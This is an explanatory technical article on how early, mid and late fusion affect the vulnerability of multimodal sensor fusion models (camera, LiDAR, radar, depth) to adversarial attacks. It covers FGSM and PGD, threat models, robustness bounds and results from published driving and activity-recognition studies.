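# Adversarial attacks on multimodal sensor fusion models: how early, mid and late fusion change vulnerability

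## What are early, mid and late fusion?

Multimodal sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor data, called modalities, in one machine-learning model. A self-driving car may use cameras, laser scanners and radar together to detect other road users, and a model that recognises human activities may combine a wrist-worn motion sensor with a camera. Engineers fuse modalities because one sensor often keeps working in conditions where another fails. Many have also expected this redundancy to protect against someone who tampers with a single sensor.

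Researchers test sensor fusion models with adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to a model's input chosen to make its output wrong. How far the damage spreads depends partly on where the model combines the data from its sensors. Designers have three broad choices: early, mid and late fusion. Researchers use these names so loosely that two papers can both report on "late" fusion after testing quite different designs.

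### What the sensors record

A camera records a grid of pixels, normally with three colour values each. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note that cameras are inexpensive and capture fine detail, which makes them good for signs, lane markings and pedestrians, but that they perform poorly in low light. A single image does not directly measure distance.

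LiDAR measures distance with infrared laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions where the pulses struck something. Automotive radar emits radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's range, direction and speed towards or away from the vehicle. Radar keeps working in fog and rain but produces far fewer points than LiDAR.

A depth camera produces an image whose pixels store distances instead of colours. Software can build a similar image from LiDAR by projecting the points onto the camera's view and filling in the gaps, and several of the driving studies do this. An inertial unit records acceleration and rotation many times a second. Cars use one to track their position when satellite navigation drops out, and phones and watches carry one too. A skeleton tracker is software that takes images, often from a depth camera, and outputs the coordinates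 of joints such as elbows and knees in each frame. A model that fuses depth images with skeletons may therefore be getting both from the same camera.

### Three places to join the data

Suppose a camera and a depth sensor face a street crossing, and a model has to decide whether a pedestrian is there. Call the colour image x₁, the depth image x₂ and the correct answer y. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, use a notation that, for two sensors, reads

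f(x) = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂))

Each g processes one sensor's data separately, and h does all the processing from the point where the data are combined. Yang and colleagues wrote this description for models that fuse at mid or late stages, but it also applies to early fusion if the two g's do almost no processing.

In early fusion, g₁ and g₂ only resize and align the two images, so that a given pixel refers to the same spot in both. Then h stacks them into one four-channel input (red, green, blue and distance) and runs a single network on it, so the first learned layer already mixes colour with distance.

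In mid fusion, g₁ and g₂ are encoders, networks that each turn one sensor's input into features. The camera encoder might output 256 numbers and the depth encoder another 256. These numbers are intermediate values that training has made useful, not predictions about pedestrians. The function h merges the two sets, for instance by placing them end to end, and further learned layers turn the merged features into an answer.

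In late fusion, g₁ and g₂ are complete detectors, and h combines their predictions without a learned layer. For example, if the camera network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and the depth network gives 0.7, h can average the scores to get 0.8. It can also take a vote or, if the detectors draw boxes around objects, match the boxes. Khan and colleagues describe a matching rule that projects a LiDAR box onto the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap by more than a set threshold.

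Whether a model uses mid or late fusion depends on what it combines from each sensor. A model that processes its sensors separately through nine tenths of its layers still uses mid fusion if it then combines their features and passes them through a learned layer.

Mid fusion is a broad category. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), a study of camera-LiDAR detectors for driving, divides it by how a model matches features from the two sensors. Some models align the features in space, for example by placing both sets on one map of the ground seen from above (bird's-eye-view features). Others use cross-attention, in which the network computes, for each element of one sensor's features, how much to take from each element of the other's. The paper reports that contemporary camera-LiDAR models mostly fuse features in one of these ways, and that advanced models seldom combine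 finished predictions.

A hybrid design can encode the camera image and attach the resulting features to raw LiDAR points, which is mid fusion for the camera data and early fusion for the LiDAR data.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation, δ, is a change an attacker makes to the input to cause the model to fail. The perturbation budget, ε, limits its size. Most studies measure size with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input, so a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 0.01. Some use the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which limits the overall change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values.

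*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny input changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the score, and the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a depth image with 10,000 readings, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, each reading adds only 0.0001, but together they raise the score by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and that high-dimensional inputs make them more so.

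Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, follows directly. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer y. The gradient of L gives, for every input number, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM takes one step of full size in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

For a linear classifier, the FGSM perturbation is the worst the L∞ budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%. For a deep network, the method only approximates the worst perturbation, because the gradient changes as the input changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works.

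Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became the reference test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark.

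Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture does not rule out isolated perturbations with much higher loss that gradient steps do not reach. A PGD result is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage. A model that scores 40% under PGD would score 40% or less against a perfect attacker with the same budget. This is a real concern when comparing fusion designs, because if PGD searches one architecture less well than another, that architecture will look more robust than it is.

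### What the attacker knows

Both gradient methods need the model's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. White-box attacks can be much more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs on perturbed examples (adversarial training). It was 46% accurate against white-box PGD and 64% accurate against black-box attacks that used perturbations computed on another network.

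Fusion adds another way for an attacker's knowledge to be partial, because the attacker may know only one branch of the model. In a white-box attack on the camera of the crossing model, the gradient runs from the output back through h and then through g₁, so the change to the image depends on what the depth sensor recorded at that moment. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows less and computes the perturbation against a single-sensor classifier built on the same encoder, without knowing how the full model merges its features or what the other sensors are recording.

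"Black-box" can also describe much cruder tests. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply eight distortions to camera images, most of them kinds of blur, and three to radar points. They set the strength of each blur directly, for example by the size of the filter, and don't search for the change that hurts the model most. These distortions are reasonable simulations of a dirty or disturbed lens, but they are a weak measure of the worst case, and a model that withstands them may still fail against PGD.

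Most attacks in this literature are untargeted, meaning that any wrong output counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output, which is harder. An attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each input or a single universal one for all inputs. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) classify sounds in video clips and use a universal perturbation, which they compute on the training clips and apply unchanged to the test clips.

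### One sensor or several

A single-source attack changes one modality and leaves the others clean. For an attack on the camera at the crossing, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(f(x₁ + δ, x₂), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A joint attack changes two or more modalities together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, give a general form that covers both cases, for any number of sensors. With two it reads

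maximise L(f(x₁ + m₁ ⊙ δ₁, x₂ + m₂ ⊙ δ₂), y), subject to ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε₂

Each sensor has its own perturbation and budget. Setting the second sensor's perturbation, δ₂, to zero leaves an attack on the camera alone, so the best joint attack is at least as damaging as the best single-sensor attack with the same budget for that sensor. PGD can miss the best joint attack, however, and find one that does less damage than the single-sensor attack.

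Each m is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies element by element, so the perturbation applies only where the mask is one. A mask of all ones lets the attacker change the whole image. Wang and colleagues also use masks that cover only the cars in the scene, to represent an attacker who can put a sticker on a vehicle but cannot alter its surroundings. Cheng and colleagues let a printed patch replace the pixels under the mask with any printable colour. The patch's area then limits the attack, but there is no limit on how much each pixel inside it can change.

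The attack budgets for different modalities are in different units. When Wang and colleagues train models on perturbed data, they allow changes of 2 units of pixel intensity for the camera and 30 centimetres for each LiDAR point. Yang and colleagues allow 8/256 of the pixel range for video frames, 0.8 for an audio spectrogram and one replaced word per sentence for text. These amounts have no common scale. If a study finds that attacks on the camera do more harm than attacks on LiDAR, the finding holds for the two budgets it used, and a different pair could reverse it.

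### Where an attacker can act

In the formulas, x₁ and x₂ are numbers that an attacker can edit. In practice, an attacker may intervene at any point from the street the sensors observe to the last step of the software.

Attackers can change the physical scene or interfere with the signal on its way into the sensor. Cheng and colleagues change the scene with patches designed for the road surface or the back of a car, and they mention earlier attacks with 3D-printed objects whose shape disturbs both the LiDAR and the camera. Attackers can interfere with the signal by using lasers to create LiDAR points where there is no object, or radio transmitters to disrupt radar. They can also use sound waves to disturb a camera's stabiliser until the image blurs, an attack that Zhou and colleagues imitate. Cheng and colleagues stress that camera patches are cheaper than attacks on LiDAR, because the patches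 need ordinary printing, whereas LiDAR attacks have needed photodiodes, laser diodes or industrial printers.

After the sensor has done its recording, an attacker with access to the computer can alter the digital input. Most experiments work at this level, including many that stand in for physical attacks, because it is cheap and repeatable. Deeper in, the attacker could change the features. In the notation above, the attack adds δ to g₁(x₁) and leaves x₁ alone:

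maximise L(h(g₁(x₁) + δ, g₂(x₂)), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who can do this already has access to the inside of the running model, so the threat is less likely on the road. Yang and colleagues use the attack mainly for diagnosis. Because it bypasses the encoder, any remaining damage comes from weakness in the fusion stage. The last place to attack is a sensor's own prediction, such as the camera's score of 0.9 for a pedestrian.

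The fusion point does not affect the first three places. It decides what exists at the other two.

| Where the attacker acts | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Sensor signal | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Digital input | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Features | Only mixed features, after the join | Each sensor's features, then the merged ones | Each sensor's features, inside its own network |
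| A sensor's own prediction | Does not exist | Does not exist | Exists |

### How the main studies use the names

Under the definitions above, some of the best-known results change category. For example, Wang and colleagues' much-cited comparison of early and late fusion is actually a comparison of early and mid fusion. Their YOLO-Early model is early fusion because it stacks the colour image with two maps made from the LiDAR points, one of depth and one of how far each filled-in value lies from a real measurement, and feeds the five channels to one detector. Their YOLO-Late model is mid fusion because it gives each sensor its own encoder, joins the features and passes them to shared layers that predict the bounding boxes.

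Zhou and colleagues define late fusion broadly enough to include joining "high-level features". The only model they classify as late fusion, a depth estimator called DORN, joins camera and radar features after separate encoders, so it too is mid fusion. Cheng and colleagues use "early fusion" for everything except combining finished predictions, so most of the "early fusion" models they attack are actually mid fusion. Khan and colleagues define early fusion as joining raw or lightly processed data, but their formula for it joins the outputs of two feature extractors.

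| Study | Its label | What the model does | Label as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Early | Stacks image and LiDAR maps as five input channels | Early |
| Wang and colleagues | Late | Joins features from two encoders, then shared layers | Mid |
| Yang and colleagues, main experiments | Mid ("concat fusion") | Joins features from three encoders before the final layers | Mid |
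| Yang and colleagues, main experiments | Late ("mean fusion") | Averages the outputs of separately trained models | Late |
| Yang and colleagues, video frames | Early | Joins several frames into one input | Early |
| Yang and colleagues, video frames | Late | Processes each frame alone and averages the outputs | Late |
| Yang and colleagues, sentiment | Early | Transformer that joins video, audio and text early on | Early, going by a one-line description |
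| Yang and colleagues, sentiment | Late | Appears to be the "concat fusion" model | Probably mid |
| Cheng and colleagues | Early (data-level) | Adds points or features derived from images to LiDAR points | Early or hybrid |
| Cheng and colleagues | Early (feature-level) | Merges features from two encoders | Mid |
| Cheng and colleagues | Decision-level | Combines separate predictions | Late |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mid-level | Merges or associates camera and radar features | Mid |
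| Zhou and colleagues | Late (DORN) | Joins features after separate encoders | Mid |
| Li and colleagues | Early | Joins encoded video features to the audio spectrogram | Hybrid |
| Li and colleagues | Middle (two versions) | Joins video features to audio features, before or after the transformer layers | Mid |
| Li and colleagues | Late | Combines the predictions of full audio and video models | Late |
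| Khan and colleagues | Early | Raw data in the definition, extracted features in the formula | Early or mid |
| Khan and colleagues | Late | Matches boxes from separate detectors | Late |

Yang and colleagues compare an early-fusion model with a "late" one on a sentiment test (judging whether a film reviewer sounds positive or negative), but they don't describe how the late model is built. Its scores under attacks on audio and on video match those of their concat-fusion model to two decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

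The "early" model of Li and colleagues is a hybrid, because it passes video through a full encoder before fusion but takes audio as a bare spectrogram. The attack changes only the audio, which has no encoder of its own. An attack on the video would have to go through the video encoder first.

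## Why would the fusion point matter?

The fusion point determines which parts of a model a tampered reading can affect. Suppose an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the camera image in the street-crossing model and leaves the depth image clean. The chain rule, which gives the derivative of a sequence of steps as the product of the steps' derivatives, shows how much of the change reaches the output. With z₁ = g₁(x₁) for the camera's features,

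change in output ≈ (∂h/∂z₁) · (∂g₁/∂x₁) · δ

The factor ∂g₁/∂x₁ measures how much the camera's own layers amplify or shrink the change, and ∂h/∂z₁ measures how strongly the output responds to the camera's features once they are fused with the depth features. Moving the fusion point moves layers from one factor to the other. It also changes whether the clean depth data has any influence on the result.

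### The path through each design

In early fusion, g₁ does almost nothing, so h contains nearly the whole network. The first learned layer computes weighted sums of the form W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, and the attack adds W₁δ to them. If a unit receives 0.4 from the camera and 0.6 from the depth image, it outputs 1.0. If the attack cuts the camera's contribution to 0.1, the unit outputs 0.7. It would also output 0.7 if the camera were clean and the depth contribution fell to 0.3, so this unit's output alone isn't enough to determine which sensor changed. A real first layer has many units, though, and training may leave some that depend almost entirely on one sensor.

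In mid fusion, an attack on the camera input does not change the features the depth encoder produces. The damage starts when the model merges them with the camera features. If the model joins the two sets end to end, the next layer adds up contributions from both, and many networks then replace negative sums with zero. Suppose the depth features contribute +2 to a unit and the attacked camera features contribute −3. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero and passes none of the depth sensor's evidence to later layers.

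Some mid-fusion models use a gate, a small network that decides from the features how much weight each sensor gets. For one feature from each sensor, the merged value is a·z₁ + (1 − a)·z₂, where a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both features. Its derivative with respect to z₁ is

a + (z₁ − z₂) · ∂a/∂z₁

The second term is the attacker's influence on the gate. If an attack on the camera raises a from 0.5 to 0.9, the weight on the clean depth feature falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the attacker didn't alter the depth image. Cross-attention has a similar weakness when the camera's features determine which depth features the network uses. The same mechanism can help the defender if the gate has been trained to lower a when the camera's features look wrong.

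When late fusion takes a weighted sum of scores, the derivative of the fused score with respect to the camera image is the camera's weight times the derivative of the camera detector's score, so it doesn't depend on the depth image. An attack on the camera image changes the camera prediction but not the depth prediction.

Late fusion's separation of the sensors can also help an attacker. If the model chooses between two answers by adding the sensors' scores, the perturbation that most hurts the camera detector also most hurts the fused model, whatever the depth sensor recorded. An attacker who knows only the camera branch can therefore compute it. In early and mid fusion, the best perturbation generally also depends on data from the sensor that isn't attacked.

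### How much one prediction can count

Late fusion can limit the damage to one sensor's prediction, but this helps only if one prediction can't decide the outcome. For example, three late-fused detectors, for a camera, a depth sensor and a radar, might decide between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Each produces a margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. An attack drives the camera's margin to −6, while the two clean sensors have margins of +1.5 each. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ), turns a margin M into the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer.

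| Combining rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the margins | (−6 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = −1 | Wrong |
| Average the probabilities | (0.002 + 0.818 + 0.818) / 3 ≈ 0.55 | Right |
| Majority vote | 2 to 1 | Right |

Averaging margins, averaging probabilities and voting are all forms of late fusion, but the same attack affects them differently. Averaging margins fails because a margin can be arbitrarily negative, so any camera margin below −3 outweighs the other two sensors, whose margins total +3. A probability can't fall below zero, so when probabilities are averaged, a camera margin of −60 does little more harm than one of −6. This protection works only if the clean sensors' probabilities average more than 0.75, which for two equal sensors means margins above about 1.1. At +1 each, a camera probability near zero would lower the overall average to 0.49. Voting would still give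 the correct result even if the clean margins were +0.1.

Limiting each sensor's influence also limits a sensor that is right when the others are wrong. In a foggy scene with no attack, the radar might have a margin of +6 while the camera and depth sensor are slightly wrong, at −0.5 each. The average margin is then about +1.7, which gives the right answer, but a majority vote goes 2 to 1 against the radar and gives the wrong one.

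With only two sensors, late fusion loses much of its protection. If an attacker pushes one sensor's probability to zero, the average is below 0.5 however confident the other sensor is, and a vote ends in a tie. With detectors that draw boxes, a rule that keeps an object only if both detectors report it lets an attacker erase the object by fooling one of them. Keeping every object that either detector reports prevents this, but lets the attacker add false objects by fooling just one.

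### A lower bound on the attack

An attacker can change a margin more when the perturbation is larger or the sensor's network is more sensitive. A Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. If the margin M₁ has Lipschitz constant K₁, then moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most K₁·d.

Take a two-sensor model that adds weighted margins, S = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, with positive weights, and answers correctly while S is above zero. An attacker changes the inputs by δ₁ and δ₂, measured in the L₂ norm. By the definition of the Lipschitz constants,

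drop in S ≤ w₁K₁‖δ₁‖ + w₂K₂‖δ₂‖

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that ab + cd is never more than √(a² + c²) · √(b² + d²). Applied to the right-hand side, it gives

drop in S ≤ √((w₁K₁)² + (w₂K₂)²) · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖²) is the size of the whole perturbation. To fool the model, the attacker has to bring S down to zero, so the drop must be at least w₁M₁ + w₂M₂. Therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂) / √((w₁K₁)² + (w₂K₂)²)

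No smaller perturbation can change the answer. If the attacker can alter only the camera input, the same steps give a bound of (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂) / (w₁K₁).

Suppose the camera has a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, and the depth sensor has a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The camera's prediction is more confident but much easier to disturb. The table gives, for several weightings, the smallest perturbation that could fool the model.

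| Weights (camera, depth) | Attack on both | Camera only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.5, 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25, 1 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.125, 1 | 1.12 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Halving the camera's weight reduces the model's total margin from 3 to 2 but raises the joint bound from 0.73 to 0.89. The joint bound is largest when each weight is proportional to M/K², which here makes the camera's weight one eighth of the depth sensor's. A designer worried about single-source attacks would set it to one quarter, which makes the two sensors equally hard to exploit.

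These weights suit only one input, because the margins change from scene to scene. They can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If the depth sensor is slightly wrong, with a margin of −0.3, equal weights let the camera correct it, for a total of +1.7. With the camera's weight at an eighth, the total is −0.05 and the model is wrong.

The joint bound also depends on the units, because it adds a change in pixel values to a change in distances. Switching the depth data from metres to centimetres alters the result. The single-sensor bounds don't have this problem, because each uses only its own sensor's units.

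### The published bounds

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, prove essentially this bound for models trained to classify video clips. Two encoders produce features, the model joins them, and one linear layer computes a score for each class. For the correct class and its closest rival, the theorem reads

‖δ‖ ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

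Here ζ is the distance of one sensor's features from the boundary between the two classes, and τ is the Lipschitz constant of that distance. The factor c, which replaces the weight, is the length of the difference between the linear layer's weight vectors for the two classes, so it is set by training. β is the difference between the two classes' biases, the fixed amounts the layer adds to their scores. With more than two classes, a full guarantee requires taking the smallest of these bounds across all wrong classes.

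Yang, Wei and colleagues call their design late fusion, but it is mid fusion by the definitions used here, since a learned layer processes the joined features. That layer is linear, so it only adds up a contribution from each sensor, which is the same kind of function that late fusion with summed scores computes. The difference is that the two encoders train together.

The paper uses the theorem to explain why attacks on one sensor often work much better than attacks on another. For single-source attacks, the numerator is the same for every sensor, and only the denominator c·τ differs. Joint training tends to favour the sensor that is easiest to learn from. That sensor gets a large c, and the model learns less from the other one, whose ζ stays small. If the favoured sensor is also sensitive to small changes, it is an obvious target for an attacker.

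An experiment on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of ten-second clips showing 31 human actions, fits this explanation. The ordinary jointly trained model was 64.3% accurate. PGD attacks on the video reduced accuracy to 61.6%, and attacks on the audio with the same numerical budget reduced it to 11.0%. The same number doesn't represent an equivalent budget for video and audio, so the size of that gap means little by itself. Removing a sensor gives better evidence of preference because it involves no budget. Accuracy was 48.0% without video and 23.0% without audio, which is still higher than the 11.0% with attacked audio.

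An appendix extends the theorem to models whose sensors interact before the last layer. Each sensor's margin may now respond to changes in the other sensor's input, so the bound needs cross-sensor Lipschitz constants. Let τ₂₁ be the sensitivity of the depth margin to the camera image, and τ₁₂ the sensitivity of the camera margin to the depth image. The denominator becomes

√((c₁τ₁₁ + c₂τ₂₁)² + (c₁τ₁₂ + c₂τ₂₂)²)

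When both cross terms are zero, this bound reduces to the earlier one. In the numerical example with equal weights, raising τ₂₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 0.73 to 0.59. To offset this, the interaction would have to raise the combined margin from 3 to about 3.7. It might, since exchanging information between sensors can produce more confident answers, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it will.

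A bound for true late fusion appears in Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*. Each sensor has its own classifier, and the model adds their scores with weights that sum to 1:

‖δ‖ ≥ (w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

The margin ξ is one classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for the highest-scoring incorrect class. Making the weights sum to 1 does not change the bound, because multiplying both weights by the same number multiplies its numerator and denominator equally.

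The proof assumes the weights are the same before and after the attack. This is correct for a fixed average, but Gong and colleagues also apply their method to dynamic late fusion, which chooses new weights for each input. An attacker may be able to change those weights if they depend on the sensor data, just as an attacker can influence the gate in a mid-fusion model, and the bound doesn't cover such an attack.

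Both papers turn their bounds into training methods. The bounds are a weak way to rank fusion points, because they guarantee that small enough attacks fail but don't show that larger ones succeed. A model with a lower bound may therefore still be more robust. Lipschitz constants for deep networks also take a lot of computation, as Yang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

### How a model divides shared information

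The bounds take the weights and margins as given. Training determines both, and an early analysis shows that ordinary training can leave a model badly exposed through one sensor even when both sensors contain the same information. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, study a quantity y that depends on three pieces of information:

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. For a camera and a LiDAR, z₁ might be colour, z₂ depth, and z₃ whatever both reveal about the presence of an object. A linear model that takes both sensors' data can read the shared part from either of them:

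f = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃), with g₁ + g₂ = β₃

Every split of β₃ into g₁ and g₂ gives perfect predictions on clean data, so clean accuracy can't show whether a split is safe or dangerous. Suppose β₁ = β₂ = 1, β₃ = 10, and a fault adds 0.1 to everything one sensor measures. If g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 9, a fault in the first sensor changes the prediction by 0.2, and a fault in the second changes it by 1.0. With an even split, a fault in either sensor changes the prediction by 0.6.

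Kim and Ghosh propose splitting the model's use of shared information between the sensors so as to minimise the worst loss from a fault in any one sensor. For independent random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error from noise in sensor 1 is σ²(β₁² + g₁²), and likewise for sensor 2. If β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3, the best split is g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 1, with an error of 5σ² for either sensor. The model should take more of the shared information from sensor 1 because it already depends more on sensor 2 for private information. Training with noise on both sensors at once leads to an even split, with errors of 3.25σ² for sensor 1 and 6.25σ² for sensor 2. If one sensor's private information is important enough, the model should take all the shared information from the other sensor.

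An appendix replaces the noise with an attack under an L∞ budget ε. For these scalar weights, an attack on sensor 1 can lower the score by at most ε(|β₁| + |g₁|). In the same example, the split of 2 and 1 again balances the sensors, and an attack on either one can lower the score by up to 3ε.

Kim and Ghosh conclude that when neither sensor's private information dominates, training against attacks on both sensors at once can protect equally well against attacks on one. This protection is not guaranteed. A joint attack lowers the score by 6ε for every split between 0 and 3, so joint training does not favor the balanced one. It could just as well produce g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 3, and an attack on sensor 2 alone would then lower the score by 5ε.

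A linear model on stacked inputs is early fusion, but it is also late fusion because its output is a sum of one prediction per sensor. The two designs differ only when nonlinear layers follow the join, so a designer can't use this analysis to choose where to fuse. The analysis does show that having redundant sensors isn't enough, because the protection depends on how the model uses the redundancy.

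How a model merges features can affect its robustness even when the fusion point stays the same. Kim and Ghosh compared two mid-fusion car detectors, one that averages camera and LiDAR features and one with a layer that learns which features to mix. They added random noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the lower of the two scores. On 3D detection of the easiest category of cars, the averaging model fell from 76.4% average precision on clean data to 47.4%, while the model with the learned layer fell from 77.8% to 62.0%. Both models used ordinary training. Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

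### Shielding or correction?

Two plausible arguments about the fusion point lead to opposite recommendations. The first is that late fusion is safer because it isolates clean sensors from attacked ones. Gong and colleagues argue in general terms that a corrupted sensor can spoil the shared representation when a model fuses features, whereas in late fusion a noisy sensor doesn't directly affect the others and the model can ignore a missing one.

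The argument correctly describes how the damage spreads, but it needs three further assumptions to show that the final answer is safer. First, the clean sensors must be able to answer correctly without the attacked one, and they are often much weaker alone. On clean data, Wang and colleagues' LiDAR-only detector scored 0.238, compared with 0.361 for the early-fusion model that also used the camera. Second, the combining rule must limit the influence of one extreme score, which an average of margins doesn't do. Third, the predictions must come from separate sources. If a model takes a vote among a colour camera, a depth camera and a skeleton tracker that runs on the depth images, an attack on the depth camera may change two of the three votes.

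An attacked sensor also differs from a missing one. A system may detect that a sensor has stopped sending data and leave it out, but an attacked sensor continues to produce confident predictions. Plain averaging provides no way to tell which prediction to discard.

Gong and colleagues' evidence comes from random noise, and it supports their training method more than it supports late fusion. When classifying the sentiment of posts containing images and text, their specially trained late-fusion model was 63.0% accurate at the highest noise level, while three models that fuse features scored between 53.9% and 59.1%. But ordinary late fusion scored 55.2%, below two of those three models, and at the middle noise level it scored below all three.

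The opposing argument is that sensor data should be combined early enough for one sensor to correct another. If a printed picture of a pedestrian lies flat on the road, the camera detector reports a person and the depth detector reports nothing. A late-fusion rule receives only these two conflicting scores, which would be much the same if a real pedestrian were beyond the depth sensor's range. A model with access to both sets of features could detect that the depth data shows flat ground where the image shows a body. Yang, Lin and colleagues base a defence on this idea, using a network that compares the sensors' features to find the sensor that is inconsistent with the rest.

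A fusion model can use one sensor to correct another only if their information overlaps. If only the camera can see that a traffic light is red, neither LiDAR data nor a late-fusion vote can correct the camera's error. When two sensors disagree, the disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong, unless the data from one looks implausible by itself. Most importantly, the model must have learned to compare the sensors. They rarely conflict in clean training data the way they do under attack, so ordinary training does little to teach the model how to handle such conflicts. Yang, Lin and colleagues found that in standard fusion models one attacked sensor could outweigh two clean ones.

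With late fusion, the camera's data cannot change the depth detector's prediction, whatever the model learns. Joint processing lets a model compare features across sensors, but it may not learn to do so. A large enough early-fusion network could even learn to copy late fusion by keeping the sensors apart internally and averaging their predictions at the end, whereas a late-fusion model can't learn to compare features it never receives together. Which design is more robust depends on the training, the sensors and the attack, and the few early results don't clearly favour either. Wang and colleagues found their early-fusion model typically more robust than the one they label late fusion, which counts as mid fusion here, but the difference was nearly negligible except in attacks on the full image. In the one 3D detector that *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) examined, a second sensor provided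 only limited defence.

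## Which fusion point holds up best in direct comparisons?

In most direct comparisons, late fusion holds up best under attack and early fusion worst. The best-known comparison, by Wang and colleagues, is an exception, because their early-fusion model did at least as well as their mid-fusion one. Few researchers have trained and attacked versions of the same model that fuse at different points, and those who have usually changed other things too, such as the size of the network.

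### Early fusion against mid fusion

Wang and colleagues built all their main models from YOLOv4, a detector that finds objects in an image in a single pass, and trained them to draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The data came from the front camera and LiDAR of cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Detectors often start from weights already trained on photographs, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch because they worried that such weights would make the fused models rely on the camera and ignore the LiDAR.

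The comparison uses mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the objects of each class without raising false alarms. On clean data, early fusion scored 0.361 and mid fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for a camera-only model and 0.238 for a model with only LiDAR depth.

Each attack used PGD to alter one sensor's data and push the predicted boxes away from their true positions. The attacker could change either all of that sensor's data or only the parts belonging to cars, which gave four attacks across the two sensors. Wang and colleagues show the results as curves and give few numbers. Early fusion did clearly better than mid fusion when the attacker could change the whole image, and the two were nearly level under the other three attacks. Both fused models held up better than a model that used only the attacked sensor.

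In the abstract of the 2022 version, Wang and colleagues state more broadly that early fusion is more robust than late fusion before adversarial training. In their results, early fusion has a substantial advantage under one of the four attacks, and that advantage is over mid fusion, not late fusion. The test set had only 202 images, so models that nearly tied could rank differently on another test set.

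Wang and colleagues repeated the work on KITTI, an older driving dataset, with 118 test images. Clean scores were 0.478 for early fusion, 0.450 for mid fusion, 0.441 for the camera alone and 0.323 for depth alone. The attacks produced mostly the same pattern as on Waymo, except that early fusion was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks. The researchers suspect that this model used the LiDAR even less than the Waymo model did. If so, the robustness is of little use, because a model that resists LiDAR attacks by ignoring the LiDAR also gains nothing from the sensor.

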